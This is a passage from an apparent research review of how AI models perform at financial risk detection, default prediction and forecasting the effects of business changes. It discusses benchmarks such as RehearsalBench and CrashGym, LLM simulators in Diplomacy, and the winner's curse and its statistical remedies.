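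*EDINET-Bench* (Sugiura, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) did include honest companies. The researchers tested models including GPT-5 on 224 annual reports from Japan, 122 of them linked to accounting fraud. The best models did only marginally better than logistic regression. Fraud was also far more common in the test than in reality, since the researchers found only 668 fraud-related cases, compared with about 41,700 annual reports in their collection. Some of the reports labelled honest may contain undiscovered fraud.

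*Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?* (Efe, Sapra and Ahmed, 2026) uses a more careful design. A restatement is a correction of accounts that a company has already published, usually because of an error rather than fraud. The study matched each of 109 calls between executives and analysts that preceded a restatement with two calls from similar companies that had none. It scored each method by how often it ranked the real case above its controls, where 0.5 is chance. A simple statistical model that used public facts, such as size, losses and a change of auditor, scored 0.651 without reading the call. A language model with 27 billion parameters read the whole transcript and scored 0.665.

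Even that small lead is doubtful. Efe and colleagues had removed the names of companies and people, but the language model still identified the exact company in 66% of the transcripts. Given only the company's name and the date of the call, it scored 0.651. Its training data may also have included the outcomes, because the model came out in 2026, after the restatements. Such look-ahead bias inflates many tests on past events.

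### Warnings of default

Financial distress has the largest data sets of the three tasks and the least favourable results for language models. Kostrzewa, Furman and colleagues (2025), in *Are Foundation Models Useful for Bankruptcy Prediction?*, used more than a million yearly records of companies in Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic. They counted a company as distressed if its last report showed debts larger than its assets, an operating loss, and short-term assets worth less than 60% of its short-term debts. Between 0.2% and 0.4% of records were labelled as distress cases, depending on how far ahead the models had to predict.

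The study compared Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, with XGBoost, a statistical method that combines many small decision trees. Both predicted distress for the same 20,000 records at each horizon. The ranking score in the table is the probability that a method rates a distressed company as riskier than a healthy one. The F1 score combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high.

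| Years ahead | XGBoost, ranking score | Llama-3.3, ranking score | XGBoost, F1 | Llama-3.3, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 0.945 | 0.465 | 0.141 |
| 1 | 0.968 | 0.914 | 0.200 | 0.091 |
| 4 | 0.891 | 0.782 | 0.024 | 0.012 |

The scores for year zero matter least, because the input data include ratios that define distress. One year ahead, XGBoost ranks companies correctly 97% of the time, but its F1 score is only 0.2. If precision and recall were equal, four out of five of its flags would be false and it would miss four out of five distressed companies. The task is hard because distress is rare, and Llama-3.3 did worse than XGBoost.

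Llama-3.3 reported probabilities that clustered around a few values, such as 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9. Thousands of companies share the same score, so a lender can't set a sensible threshold. The model also took about 89 minutes to process 20,000 records, while XGBoost took 0.007 seconds.

In *V4FinBench* (2026), a later study of the same data, a smaller Llama model still scored only 0.568 for ranking risk one year ahead, even after extra training on the task. That is little better than chance, and XGBoost scored 0.937 on the same records. A neural network designed for tables matched or beat methods like XGBoost, so the weakness seems to come from using a language model to process rows of numbers.

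Both Llama models are old, and Kostrzewa and colleagues say that reasoning models might do better. Nobody seems to have run a good study of a current reasoning model on data where financial distress is as rare as it is in practice. An agent could also avoid the problem by running a statistical model and explaining its result, and the prediction would then be as good as that model's.

### What a fair test needs

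A language model asked about the risks of a loan will readily list rising interest rates, dependence on a few customers, cyberattacks and the loss of key staff. These risks may all be real, but nearly every company faces them, so the list would look much the same for a firm about to fail as for a healthy one. In the loan example, a warning that lower sales could strain repayments would have been correct with or without the footnote. Only flagging the 0.5 million dollars of other yearly debt payments would have shown that the agent had found the problem.

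The strength of a flag is the share of bad cases that get it divided by the share of good cases that get it. In the payments example this is 90% / 5% = 18, so a flag raises the odds that a payment is wrong from 1:99 to 18:99. A warning that appears for every company has a strength of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, however well the model words it. The same is true of the flags from the seven models in Panda's test that flagged every set of accounts.

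A fair test therefore needs cases with known outcomes, including plenty of sound ones. Problems must be about as rare in the test as in real use, or there must be enough sound cases to calculate how the system would perform at that rarity. The test also has to count the risks the system missed. Most of the tests don't meet the requirement on rarity.

| Test | Task | Share of cases with a real problem | Can it measure false alarms? |
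|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | Errors in accounts | 59% | Yes, on 43 correct sets |
| Liu and colleagues | Misleading passages | 100% | No |
| Sugiura and colleagues | Accounting fraud | 54% | Yes, on 102 reports |
| Efe and colleagues | Restatements | 33% | Only as a ranking against controls |
| *V4FinBench* | Financial distress | 0.19% to 0.36% | Yes |

A company can run such a test on its own past records. If a system raises no false alarms on n sound cases, its true false-alarm rate is probably below about 3/n, so it takes around 300 sound cases to show a rate under 1%. Missed risks are harder to count. In the payments example, a random check of 500 unflagged payments would find a wrong one only about half the time. Planting known errors among the payments and counting how many the system flags takes less work, provided nothing marks them as planted, as the stray decimals did in Panda's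 accounts.

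## Can they predict what a business change will do?

A lender who predicts that a borrower will default learns within a few years whether the prediction was right. Predictions about the effects of a price rise or a new phone system are harder to check, because the company never sees what would have happened otherwise. The most direct test of AI models on such questions, from November 2026, uses a simulator to supply that missing outcome. The models usually predicted the right direction but overstated the size of several effects, although some of the "true" sizes used for comparison are assumptions.

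### The Commonwealth Bank voice bot

In June 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia put an AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line. According to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*, the bot identified what callers wanted and passed them to a specialist when needed. The next month the bank said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because, ITPro reported, the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

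But staff said calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and the bank reversed the cuts in August. The bank told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The union says managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that the rise in calls would last for months.

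Both sides could have been right about the calls. Suppose the line took 50,000 calls a week before the bot, and something unrelated would have raised that to 55,000. If the bot removed 2,000 of those, staff would still face 53,000, and managers would see a rise of 3,000 even though the bot had reduced calls. The bank needs the 2,000 to judge the bot and the 53,000 to decide how many people to employ. But its records contain only the totals before and after the bot, so it would have to estimate the 55,000 to work out the bot's effect.

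Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts* reported that by May 2026 the bank's text chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without a human. It also cited a Bloomberg report that hundreds of outsourced chat jobs had gone. Again, the share of conversations resolved doesn't show how much work the chatbot saved, because customers may ask an easily opened chatbot questions they would never have phoned about.

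A randomised trial can estimate the missing figure. The bank could have sent a random half of its callers to the bot and compared the two groups. But callers share a queue, so if the bot shortens it, the other half waits less too, and the comparison understates the benefit. Small effects also need very large trials. In the subscription case, if 3% of subscribers normally left, a trial would need roughly 466,000 in each group to reliably detect the target change of 0.1 percentage points. That is several times more subscribers than the company had. A firm deciding whether to sign a single large loan can't run such a trial, because it has nothing to randomise.

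### A simulated call centre

Siddiqui and Perera (2026), in *RehearsalBench*, avoid the problem by simulating a bank's call centre, where they can run the same calls with and without a change and subtract one result from the other. They built the simulator from the 1999 records of an anonymous bank, which gave them the rate at which each type of call arrives, how long staff take to handle it, how often people call again, and how long callers wait before they hang up. Patience is hard to estimate because the records show its limit only for callers who hung up. A caller who got an answer after three minutes might have waited much longer, so they used a statistical method that allows for such incomplete observations.

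Each simulated call has an arrival time, a type, a handling time and a maximum time the caller will wait. Callers who reach that maximum hang up and may try again. Siddiqui and Perera set up the simulator with data from the first half of 1999, tested it on the second half, and tested it again on a US bank's records from 2001 to 2003. The simulator reproduced the overall results in both tests. This supports its model of queues, but not its model of AI voice agents, which neither bank had.

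The benchmark contains 14 fictional banks whose call volumes, handling times and other features vary around the values in the real records. At two of them, no available plan reliably beats making no change, and three others have a hiring freeze. An AI model goes through two phases at each bank.

In the planning phase, the AI system reads 26 weeks of management reports, the staff roster, a list of costs and the wishes of departments such as Finance. It can buy more evidence, such as a trial of one change for $15,000 per two weeks. It then picks a plan from eight types of change: staffing, opening hours, call routing, callbacks, an AI voice agent, AI assistance for staff, online self-service and coaching. The score is the plan's gain over making no change, as a percentage of the total cost of making no change. That cost includes a dollar value for repeat calls and lost callers. A plan that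 breaches the bank's minimum service level scores zero.

The forecasting phase starts in a fresh conversation. Every model gets the same list of changes, whatever plan it chose earlier, and predicts how each change would affect the share of callers who hang up, the average wait, the handling time, the rate of repeat calls and the cost of staff. Each prediction includes a best estimate and a range that should contain the simulated effect 80% of the time.

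### How to score a range

Siddiqui and Perera grade these ranges with the interval score, a standard measure in statistics. For a range from l to u and an outcome y, the score is

(u − l) + (2/a) × (the distance by which y falls outside the range)

where a is the share of outcomes that the range may miss. Lower is better. For an 80% range, a is 0.2, so each unit of miss costs 10 points. If a forecaster gives the range 2 to 6 and the outcome is 9, the width is 4 and the miss is 3, for a score of 4 + 10 × 3 = 34. The range 0 to 10 contains the outcome and scores only its width, 10. A narrow range of 8 to 10 would have scored 2.

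The score encourages forecasters to report the range they actually believe. Raising the upper end of a range by a small amount d always adds d to the penalty, but takes 10d off it if the outcome is above the range. Raising it therefore helps only while the forecaster thinks there is more than a 10% chance of an outcome above the range. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the best range leaves what the forecaster thinks is exactly a 10% chance on each side.

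The benchmark measures how much a model's average score improves on a baseline that always predicts zero effect with a range of zero width. That baseline is easy to beat. If the true effect is 3, the baseline scores 30 (lower is better), while a forecaster who doesn't even know the direction of the effect could give a range of −4 to 4 and score 8, a 73% improvement. Some of the models' improvement must therefore come simply from giving a range.

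### What the ten models got right and wrong

Siddiqui and Perera ran ten models twice at each bank on 30 and 31 October 2026. The models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 from Anthropic, and one each from Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. Mistral's model finished too few runs to be ranked.

Seven of the other nine chose plans worth 5% to 7% of the cost of making no change. GPT-6 Astra led with 6.8%, and GPT-6.1 Sol reached 6.5% at about a sixth of the price. In one of Astra's runs, Finance wanted to cut the payroll by 10%. Astra found that 15,957 weekday calls between 9 p.m. and midnight reached a recorded message because nobody was on duty. It moved existing staff hours to the evenings and the morning peak, and declined to promise the payroll cut. The plan was worth $156,683 over 13 weeks. Astra forecast that 11.0% of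 callers would hang up, and in the simulation 10.6% did.

The weakest planners failed in different ways. GPT-6 Luna's plans cost more than doing nothing in 43% of its runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash left the call centre unchanged in 75% of its runs, mostly at banks where a change would have helped. No model explicitly recommended doing nothing, even at the two banks where that was the best choice.

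In the forecasting phase, the nine models improved on the zero baseline by 53% to 77%, and Astra again came first. Each model's average forecast across its runs had the right direction for every effect, including some that were not obvious. For example, coaching made more callers hang up because it took staff off the phones. But for three effects, every model's average forecast was too large.

| Change | Effect | In the simulator | Models' average forecasts |
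|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistance for staff | Shorter handling time | 8.6 seconds | 9.0 to 12.6 seconds |
| Callbacks | Shorter wait | 0.2 seconds | 1.1 to 5.4 seconds |
| AI voice agent | More repeat calls | 0.10 percentage points | 0.46 to 0.58 percentage points |

The roughly fivefold overstatement for the voice agent is the most striking result and the least well supported. The simulator can work out the effect of a new roster from the call records, but it has no such records for AI voice agents, so Siddiqui and Perera drew the agent's effects from ranges. They cite a Gartner survey for the share of calls that an agent resolves, but no published measurement for the rise in repeat calls. If real voice agents raise repeat calls by half a percentage point, the simulator was wrong and the models did not overstate the effect.

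The ratio also makes the error sound larger than it is. At a bank with 10,000 calls a week, the simulator's figure amounts to 10 extra repeat calls a week and the models' forecasts to about 50. An agent that resolved a quarter of the calls would spare staff 2,500 calls a week, so the error would rarely change the decision.

The result for callbacks looks more reliable. The simulated bank offers a callback only when the expected wait exceeds five minutes, and in the Astra example the average wait was 38 seconds. If that is typical, few callers would be offered one, and a careful reader of the reports could have predicted an effect close to zero. The error for AI assistance is smaller, at 5% to 47%, and the simulator's assumption about AI assistance is based on a published study.

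Siddiqui and Perera suggest that the models may have relied on sales material. Each bank's documents include a vendor's note with flattering claims about its voice agent, and the reference figures that models can request from vendors overstate effects by up to about six times. The researchers haven't yet tested this explanation by removing the material. Reliance on this material would explain the inflated benefits better than the inflated repeat calls, which count against the vendor.

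The models also differed in how reliable their uncertainty ranges were. The best forecasters' 80% ranges contained the simulated effect 80% to 100% of the time, so they were if anything too wide. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figure was often only 11% to 50%.

Outsiders can't yet check much of this. Siddiqui works for the company Afterflow, which has published the results but keeps the simulator, scoring code and fictional banks private to protect future tests. The call records are also more than 20 years old and predate the banking apps that took over many simple requests.

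### The 33 real changes

Siddiqui and Perera also tested whether the ranking of models holds outside the simulator, by asking the models to forecast the effects of 33 changes that organisations had really made. Sixteen involved software teams adopting AI coding tools, nine were at government call centres, six were randomised workplace trials and two were at the US bank. To limit look-ahead bias, the researchers disguised the cases and excluded any model that already seemed to know an outcome.

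The two rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.92 across 12 models (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The benchmark ranked the better forecaster of real changes higher in 89% of pairs of models, compared with 67% for a ranking by price. But the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.50 to 0.92, and the correlation falls to 0.73 without the two changes at the US bank. The models' scores on the real changes were also close together, so the order in the middle of the table could easily shift.

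The baseline here was fairer because it predicted no effect but gave a sensible range based on how much the same measure usually moved. Mid-ranked models still beat it. The test shares the weakness of the Commonwealth Bank case, because only the six randomised trials have a control group. For the other 27 changes, the "effect" is the difference between before and after, so the 3,000 extra calls in the earlier example would count as an effect of the bot. Scaling the scores by ordinary variation reduces this problem but can't remove the influence of an unrelated event that happened at the same time.

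Models whose predicted ranges were well calibrated in the simulator also tended to be well calibrated on the real changes, with a correlation of 0.78. Part of the high correlation between rankings may therefore reflect good judgement of uncertainty more than knowledge of what changes do.

### Trends, optimism and presentation

Any forecast of a change needs a baseline, which is the result if the company does nothing. A model usually has to build it from past figures. Researchers have studied this step most closely in forecasts of stock returns, because the actual returns are known within weeks.

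*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) mostly tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In each of 1,283 contests that people had also entered, GPT-4o was given 12 weeks of returns for ten unnamed stocks and asked to rank them for the following week. It expected recent winners to keep winning, and gave the latest week more than ten times the weight of the week before, compared with about three times for the human forecasters. Recent winners actually tended to do slightly worse, so its rankings tended to be the reverse of what happened.

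Two of the researchers' checks matter for company forecasts. When they relabelled the same numbers as changes in cash flow, GPT-4o treated them in much the same way. They also created artificial market returns, ranging from series where a good month was usually followed by another good one to series where it was usually followed by a bad one. Across that range, the weight GPT-4o gave the latest month fell only from 6.6 to 5.9, so it expected recent returns to continue even when they tended to reverse.

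GPT-4o was also too optimistic. For 485 cases with up to ten years of monthly returns, its average forecast for the next month was 2.0%, while the past average was 1.38% and the actual result 1.12%. Compounded over a year, the forecast comes to about 27% and the actual result to about 14%. The gap between them was not statistically significant in this sample, though it was in an earlier run with 10,000 requests. GPT-4o's 80% ranges contained the outcome 69% of the time, while ranges taken directly from past returns would have contained it 78% of the time. GPT-4o still did far better than the human executives in a survey on forecasting the stock market, whose ranges contained the outcome 36% of the time.

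The type of chart also affected GPT-4o's answers, which were more optimistic with a bar chart of past returns than with a line chart of prices for the same history. Studies find the opposite in people. A finance team's forecast may therefore depend on which chart of the same data it pastes into a request.

Better instructions helped only a little. The most effective one, a summary of research on this bias, reduced the weight on the latest month by about a third. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved much like GPT-4o, but all these models are at least a year old.

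Later work confirms the bias in some newer models. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on artificial series in which each value equals ρ times the previous one plus random noise. If ρ is 0, the latest value doesn't help predict the next. If ρ is 0.4 and sales were 20 above normal last month, the best forecast is 8 above normal. Qwen reacted too strongly throughout. For every point by which it raised its forecast, the outcome fell short of the forecast by an average of 0.46 points when ρ was 0 and 0.26 points when ρ was 1.

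Gao and his co-authors then trained the model further on about 30,000 examples with the correct forecasts, and the overreaction became too small to distinguish from zero. On real returns of large US companies, similar training changed the model's weight on the latest month from positive to negative, which matched the data. The training costs a few hundred dollars, but it teaches the model the pattern in one kind of data. A company's sales often follow trends, so a model trained to expect stock prices to reverse could underreact to changes in sales.

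The bias varies by task and model. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed human-like bias in longer-term forecasts but not in short-term ones. In the simulated asset markets of *Machine Spirits* (2026), GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash kept prices close to their fundamental value, while some less capable models produced bubbles. A capable model can work out the right price in such a market, but it cannot work out next year's sales in the same way.

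The broadest evidence on business judgements comes from *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026), which tested 16 models. Each model gave the probability that a venture or plan would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. The two should add up to 100%, so if a model gives 60% for success and 50% for failure, the extra 10 points count as optimism. Fourteen models leaned optimistic, GPT-5.4 by 10.0 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 leaned pessimistic by 5.1 and 7.7 points. The test measures consistency, so it can't show which probability was wrong.

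Warning GPT-5.4 about optimism removed only about a third of its tilt. Adding one sentence of good or bad background, such as whether a founder had experience in the industry, moved the estimates of the two models tested by 20 to 26 points in total. But when the scenario stated a base rate, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, all the models reported it correctly and the tilt disappeared. A firm that knows how often its past product launches met their targets should therefore include that figure in the request.

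### Simulated investors and customers

Another way to predict the effect of a change is to have AI models play the customers and count what they do. Human-like bias is useful for this. *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (Markus' Academy, 2026) summarises a talk by Clifton Green, one of the researchers behind the GPT-4o study. He argued for two types of model, a human-like one to simulate the public and an expert one to give advice, and described today's systems as a mix of both.

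*Are LLMs Good Financial User Simulators?* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models imitate particular people. Eighty participants traded US shares with virtual money. For each person and day, a model received the person's profile, past trades, holdings and recent activity in the app, along with market news, and predicted what the person would do the next day. The data cover 1,239 person-days, and participants traded on 307 of them.

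No model reliably beat a rule that predicts a trade if the person traded the day before. The rule was right 79.8% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most accurate model, was right 79.2% of the time but correctly predicted only 35% of the days with a trade. Always predicting "no trade" would have been right 75.2% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna predicted trades at close to the real overall rate, but often on the wrong days.

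Predicting the details of trades was harder still. On days when people traded, the best model correctly predicted whether they bought, sold or did both 42.0% of the time, while always guessing "both" would have scored 41.4%. Even when the models could name five shares, the list included one the person really bought at most about 41% of the time. The researchers also followed three portfolios that copied the model's choices. Two ended within 2 percentage points of the real portfolios. The third lost 8.4%, while the person it imitated gained 11.0%.

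GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy at predicting whether a person would trade fell by 23 points when the researchers withheld recent trades. Withholding any other type of information made no reliable difference. Like the simple rule, the model was largely assuming that people would carry on as before. That is a serious limit for a company that wants to know how customers would respond to a price rise, because it needs to know whether they will change their behaviour. The pilot was small, used virtual money and didn't test any change in conditions, so simulated customers might do better or worse on that question.

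*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested models under changed conditions by having them imitate the participants in published experiments on business operations. The models reproduced the direction of the effects but not their size, much as in the call centre test. In one experiment, people forecast the next day's demand. When demand is stable, the best forecast ignores the latest day, so the ideal reaction to it is 0. People overreact, and so did the models, but the strength of the reaction ranged from 0.15 for DeepSeek to 0.40 for Qwen-72B. The same simulated customers could therefore react more or less strongly depending on the model used. A company could use them to choose which of several offers to try first, then measure the size of the effect on real customers.

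## Does testing options in a simulation lead to better decisions?

In the simulated call centre, the AI models overstated several effects, yet most of them still chose useful plans. Even a large forecast error may not change which option is chosen, though a small one can if two options are close. A simulation's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether it improves decisions. In the few direct tests, access to a good simulator improved choices, but when a language model had to simulate how rivals would act, plans looked far better than they were.

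### Regret and the value of an experiment

Regret is the difference in outcome between the best available choice and the choice made. Suppose a company can pick one of three plans truly worth 5, 4 and 1 million dollars. Picking the second plan means a regret of 1 million, and picking the third means 4 million. A simulator that overstates all three by 3 million makes large errors but causes no regret, because it still ranks the plans correctly.

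The value of an experiment is the regret it avoids:

V = (mean regret without the experiment) − (mean regret with it)

If the company picks among the three plans at random, its mean regret is (0 + 1 + 4) / 3, or about 1.67 million. If a simulation leads it to choose the best plan 80% of the time and the second-best otherwise, mean regret falls to 0.2 million. The simulation is then worth about 1.47 million per decision, minus what it costs to run.

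The results of the rejected plans are counterfactuals, so only a researcher with a simulator can calculate regret exactly.

### A laboratory copy of a crashing market

*CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of experiments in a simulated market that is about to crash. One investor has bought heavily with borrowed money. Someone then sells a large block and the price drops. In some versions of the market, the fall forces the investor to sell too, and in others the dealer who normally buys from sellers cuts back its offers. Some versions have both problems and some have neither.

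Before the crash, an AI agent must choose between two measures: making the investor sell half of the position early, or posting a standing offer to buy throughout the crash. The better measure depends on the market. The agent sees a summary of the market without a crash and a description of what might go wrong. In the laboratory condition, it can also order up to eight experiments on a copy of the market, which has the same settings but different random trades. Each experiment compares eight runs that use a measure with eight that don't.

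Once the agent has decided, the simulator runs both measures on the target market. The score depends on how far and for how long the price stays below its earlier level, and on trading fees, so regret is measured in the simulator's own units, not dollars. Lu and colleagues created 24 new markets and used each one twice, giving 48 decisions per condition. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was the only model that completed all of them.

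| What Luna could use | Mean regret | Better measure chosen, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| No experiments | 8.878 | 30 |
| Placebo experiments | 6.509 | 33 |
| Laboratory with the same rules as the target | 3.785 | 37 |
| Laboratory with simpler traders | 2.660 | 44 |

The laboratory with the target's rules cut mean regret by 5.092, or 57%, with a 95% interval from 1.028 to 9.507. Luna's wrong choices fell from 18 to 11, and mean regret per wrong choice fell from 23.7 to 16.5. The evidence is only moderately strong because the laboratory helped in 13 markets, hurt in seven and made no difference in four, and a stricter test gave a 7.5% probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large.

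In the placebo condition, Luna had the same tools, but every experiment returned the same report from an unrelated market, with the measured effects set to zero. This shows how much Luna gains from just using the tools and reading about a crash. Compared with no experiments, the placebo cut mean regret by 2.369, almost half as much as the laboratory did. Neither this reduction nor the laboratory's advantage over the placebo was statistically reliable. Luna clearly did better with the laboratory than without it, but experimenting on the specific market it faced may explain only part of the gain.

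In the simpler simulator, one trader keeps a fixed mix of strategies, while in the target environment it shifts towards whichever strategy would have earned more. The simpler simulator did at least as well as the more detailed one, though the difference was within the range of chance. A company that pays for a more detailed simulator should therefore check whether the detail changes which option ranks first.

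Luna also failed to make full use of the laboratory results. On an earlier set of 24 markets, a rule that picked the measure with the higher laboratory score was right 46 times out of 48, with a mean regret of 0.59. Luna was right 39 times, with a mean regret of 4.55. The rule had an advantage because it had complete scores for both measures, whereas Luna had summaries that compared each measure with a different baseline. Still, the result suggests that a company with a trustworthy simulator should let a program rank the options, as Pang and Sayama's subscription system does.

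The other models' records are incomplete. Technical failures left GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra with only 20 and 16 of the 48 planned comparisons. Most of Terra's failures occurred when it had tools, so the decisions it completed may not be typical. In the earlier study, which has complete records, the laboratory reduced mean regret for all four models tested. Terra's fell the most, from 19.902 to 3.550. Lu and colleagues treat those results as exploratory because they chose the analysis after seeing the outcomes.

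The test is also easy. The agent has two options, whereas a company may have dozens, and the experiments cost nothing. Most importantly, the simulator is almost identical to the target. The result shows that an agent can benefit from a nearly perfect simulator, but a company's simulator may have the wrong rules.

### When a language model is the simulator

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a much less reliable simulator, a language model that predicts what will happen next. It used the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players move armies and fleets across a map of Europe to capture supply centres. Players write their orders in secret and all orders take effect together, so each player's result depends on the other six, much as the result of a price cut depends on competitors. Unlike a market, the game has exact rules, so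 a program can check any prediction.

In the main test, an older game-playing program called DipNet chose the orders. A game counted as a success if the player had at least as many supply centres after ten rounds as at the start. In the real game, DipNet succeeded from 65.0% of 500 starting positions. The researchers then had it play from the same positions with a language model simulating the game. The model was given only that player's orders and predicted the board after each round. Finally, the researchers replayed the resulting orders in the real game.

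| Language model used as simulator | Success inside the model | Success of the same plans in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on past games | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on past games | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.0% | 38.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 83.6% | 39.8% |

With three of the four simulators, plans that worked about five times out of six in simulation worked about two times out of five when replayed in the real game. Planning in the real game worked much better. The replay was a harsh test because it carried out the orders unchanged even when the real board diverged from the simulated one, whereas a company would normally revise a plan as results came in.

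Most of the error came from not knowing the other players' orders. Qwen3-8B predicted the whole next board correctly 65.1% of the time when it was given everyone's orders, compared with 20.8% when it was given only one player's. Having everyone's orders also shrank the gap between imagined and real success from 41 percentage points to 5. Larger models and a longer history of the game didn't help much. But a company can't know its competitors' decisions in advance.

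In a second test, the player could adjust its orders each turn. The language model predicted the board after each of several possible sets of orders, and the player carried out the most promising set. When the model knew the rivals' orders and had trained on 320,000 past moves, using its predictions to choose among ten sets worked nearly as well as using the exact rules. When it didn't know the rivals' orders, choosing this way gained the player almost nothing. As the number of sets grew, the predicted gain from the chosen set kept rising, but the real gain did not.

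The opponents all used the same fixed program, so human rivals might produce different results. Other people's actions also matter less in some decisions. Ni and colleagues ran a similar test on trades from Polymarket, a market for bets on future events. Giving a small Qwen model the other traders' orders made it about 22 percentage points more accurate at predicting the price's direction when the trader in question did nothing, but only about one point more when that trader placed a large order. A simulation is therefore safer when the company's own action largely determines the result, as with loan payments, than when the result depends on how competitors respond.

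### Why the best option looks better than it is

In Diplomacy, the predicted gain rose with the number of candidates at least partly because random errors raise the highest estimate more when there are more candidates. This applies to any simulator that makes errors. Suppose a company simulates ten options, all of them truly worth nothing. Each estimate is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of $1 million. On average, the option with the highest estimate appears to be worth about $1.54 million. All ten estimates would be zero or less only about once in 1,024 attempts.

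Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Other researchers call it the winner's curse. It grows with the number of options. In the same example, the best of four appears to be worth 1.03 million, the best of 16 about 1.77 million and the best of 100 about 2.51 million. An AI agent can produce 100 options almost as easily as four, which makes this error easier to make.

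If all the options are equally good, choosing the one with the luckiest result is no worse than choosing any other. The company is harmed when it also uses the inflated figure for other purposes, such as deciding whether the change is worth its cost. If the option that looks best of the ten worthless ones costs 1 million to carry out, the company will probably go ahead and lose the money.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, connect overstatement and regret in an identity. Suppose two options are truly worth 5 and 4 million, but a company estimates them at 4.5 and 6 million. It picks the second option, whose estimate is 2 million above its own true value and 1 million above the true value of the better option. The difference between those two gaps, 1 million, is the regret. Berman and colleagues conclude that a company generally does best to choose an option using all its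 data without any correction, but may need a correction to predict what the chosen option will deliver.

The overstatement is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the option with the best estimate is then more often a good one. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their simulated figures, but this pattern held.

### Three ways to correct the estimate

One remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average. Suppose the true values of the options vary with a standard deviation of s around their average, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of e. Under normal distributions, the best guess for an option's true value is

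average + s² / (s² + e²) × (estimate − average)

If s and e are both 1 million and the average is zero, the company should halve every estimate. Of ten options, the one with the highest estimate will on average appear to be worth about 2.18 million and really be worth about 1.09 million. The real value is still higher than that of a random pick, which would be worth nothing on average.

Shrinking all the estimates by the same factor doesn't change their order, but the order can change when some estimates are less reliable and so shrink more. Suppose option A is estimated at 3 million with an error of 2 million, and option B at 2 million with an error of 0.5 million. If s is again 1 million, A shrinks to 0.6 million and B to 1.6 million, so the company should choose B.

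*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested shrinkage on AI systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the versions that score better on a small test. With 16 test questions, the winning versions' measured advantage was on average 5.0 percentage points too high, and shrinkage reduced the error to 0.6 points. When the systems repeated the process many times on the same 16 questions, their final scores were 13 to 20 points too high, compared with 1 to 5 points with 256 questions. Stricter rules for accepting a new version didn't reliably produce better final systems, so shrinkage will probably improve a company's forecast more than its choice.

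A second remedy is to test the winner again on fresh random draws. The winner scored highest partly through luck, which doesn't carry over to new runs. In the example with ten worthless options, the second estimate would average zero. Hu and Tang found that testing the winner on 64 questions kept out of the selection removed the average bias, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. A company that experiments on real customers has to set some of them aside for the second test, whereas a simulator can easily produce new draws. If new draws aren't available, *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers a way to calculate an uncertainty range that allows for the selection.

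The third remedy is to compare the options on identical random draws, as the call centre simulator does with its calls. A busy week then affects every option equally and cancels out. If two results each have a standard deviation of 1 million and are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of 1.41 million. If identical draws give the results a correlation of 0.9, that falls to 0.45 million, and the company needs only a tenth as many runs for the same precision. The best of the ten worthless options would then appear about 0.49 million better than making no change, instead of 1.54 million.

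CrashGym also uses identical draws. A language model that predicts the outcome itself can't easily do this, because it may predict different behaviour from the rivals for each option. In Diplomacy, researchers changed a player's orders in ways that had no effect on the next board. When the two trained Qwen models weren't given the rivals' orders, they still predicted a different board in 52% and 60% of these cases.

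These remedies deal with random error, but not with wrong rules in the simulator. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated placing refugees in cities to increase employment, and designed the data so that no placement policy could beat a random one. They then used a common method that fits a statistical model to past outcomes, uses it to choose placements, and uses a model again to estimate the benefit. The estimated gain was around 60%, although the true gain was zero, because the method favoured placements for which the model was too optimistic.

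The usual safeguard is to choose an option using one part of the data and evaluate it using another. Bastani and colleagues show that this isn't enough, because a model fitted to the second part can have the same bias as the model fitted to the first. Of 55 papers reporting such gains in *Management Science*, 53 used a model to estimate them. Pang and Sayama's subscription program has the same weakness, since it uses one churn formula both to pick the discount and to predict its benefit.

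Past random trials offer a better check. If a company once gave subscribers random discounts, it can test a new discount policy by looking only at those who happened to get the discount the policy would have given them, and weighting them to represent everyone. The company doesn't have to predict what the others would have done, but if there were many possible discounts, few subscribers will match.

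### Stress scenarios written by language models

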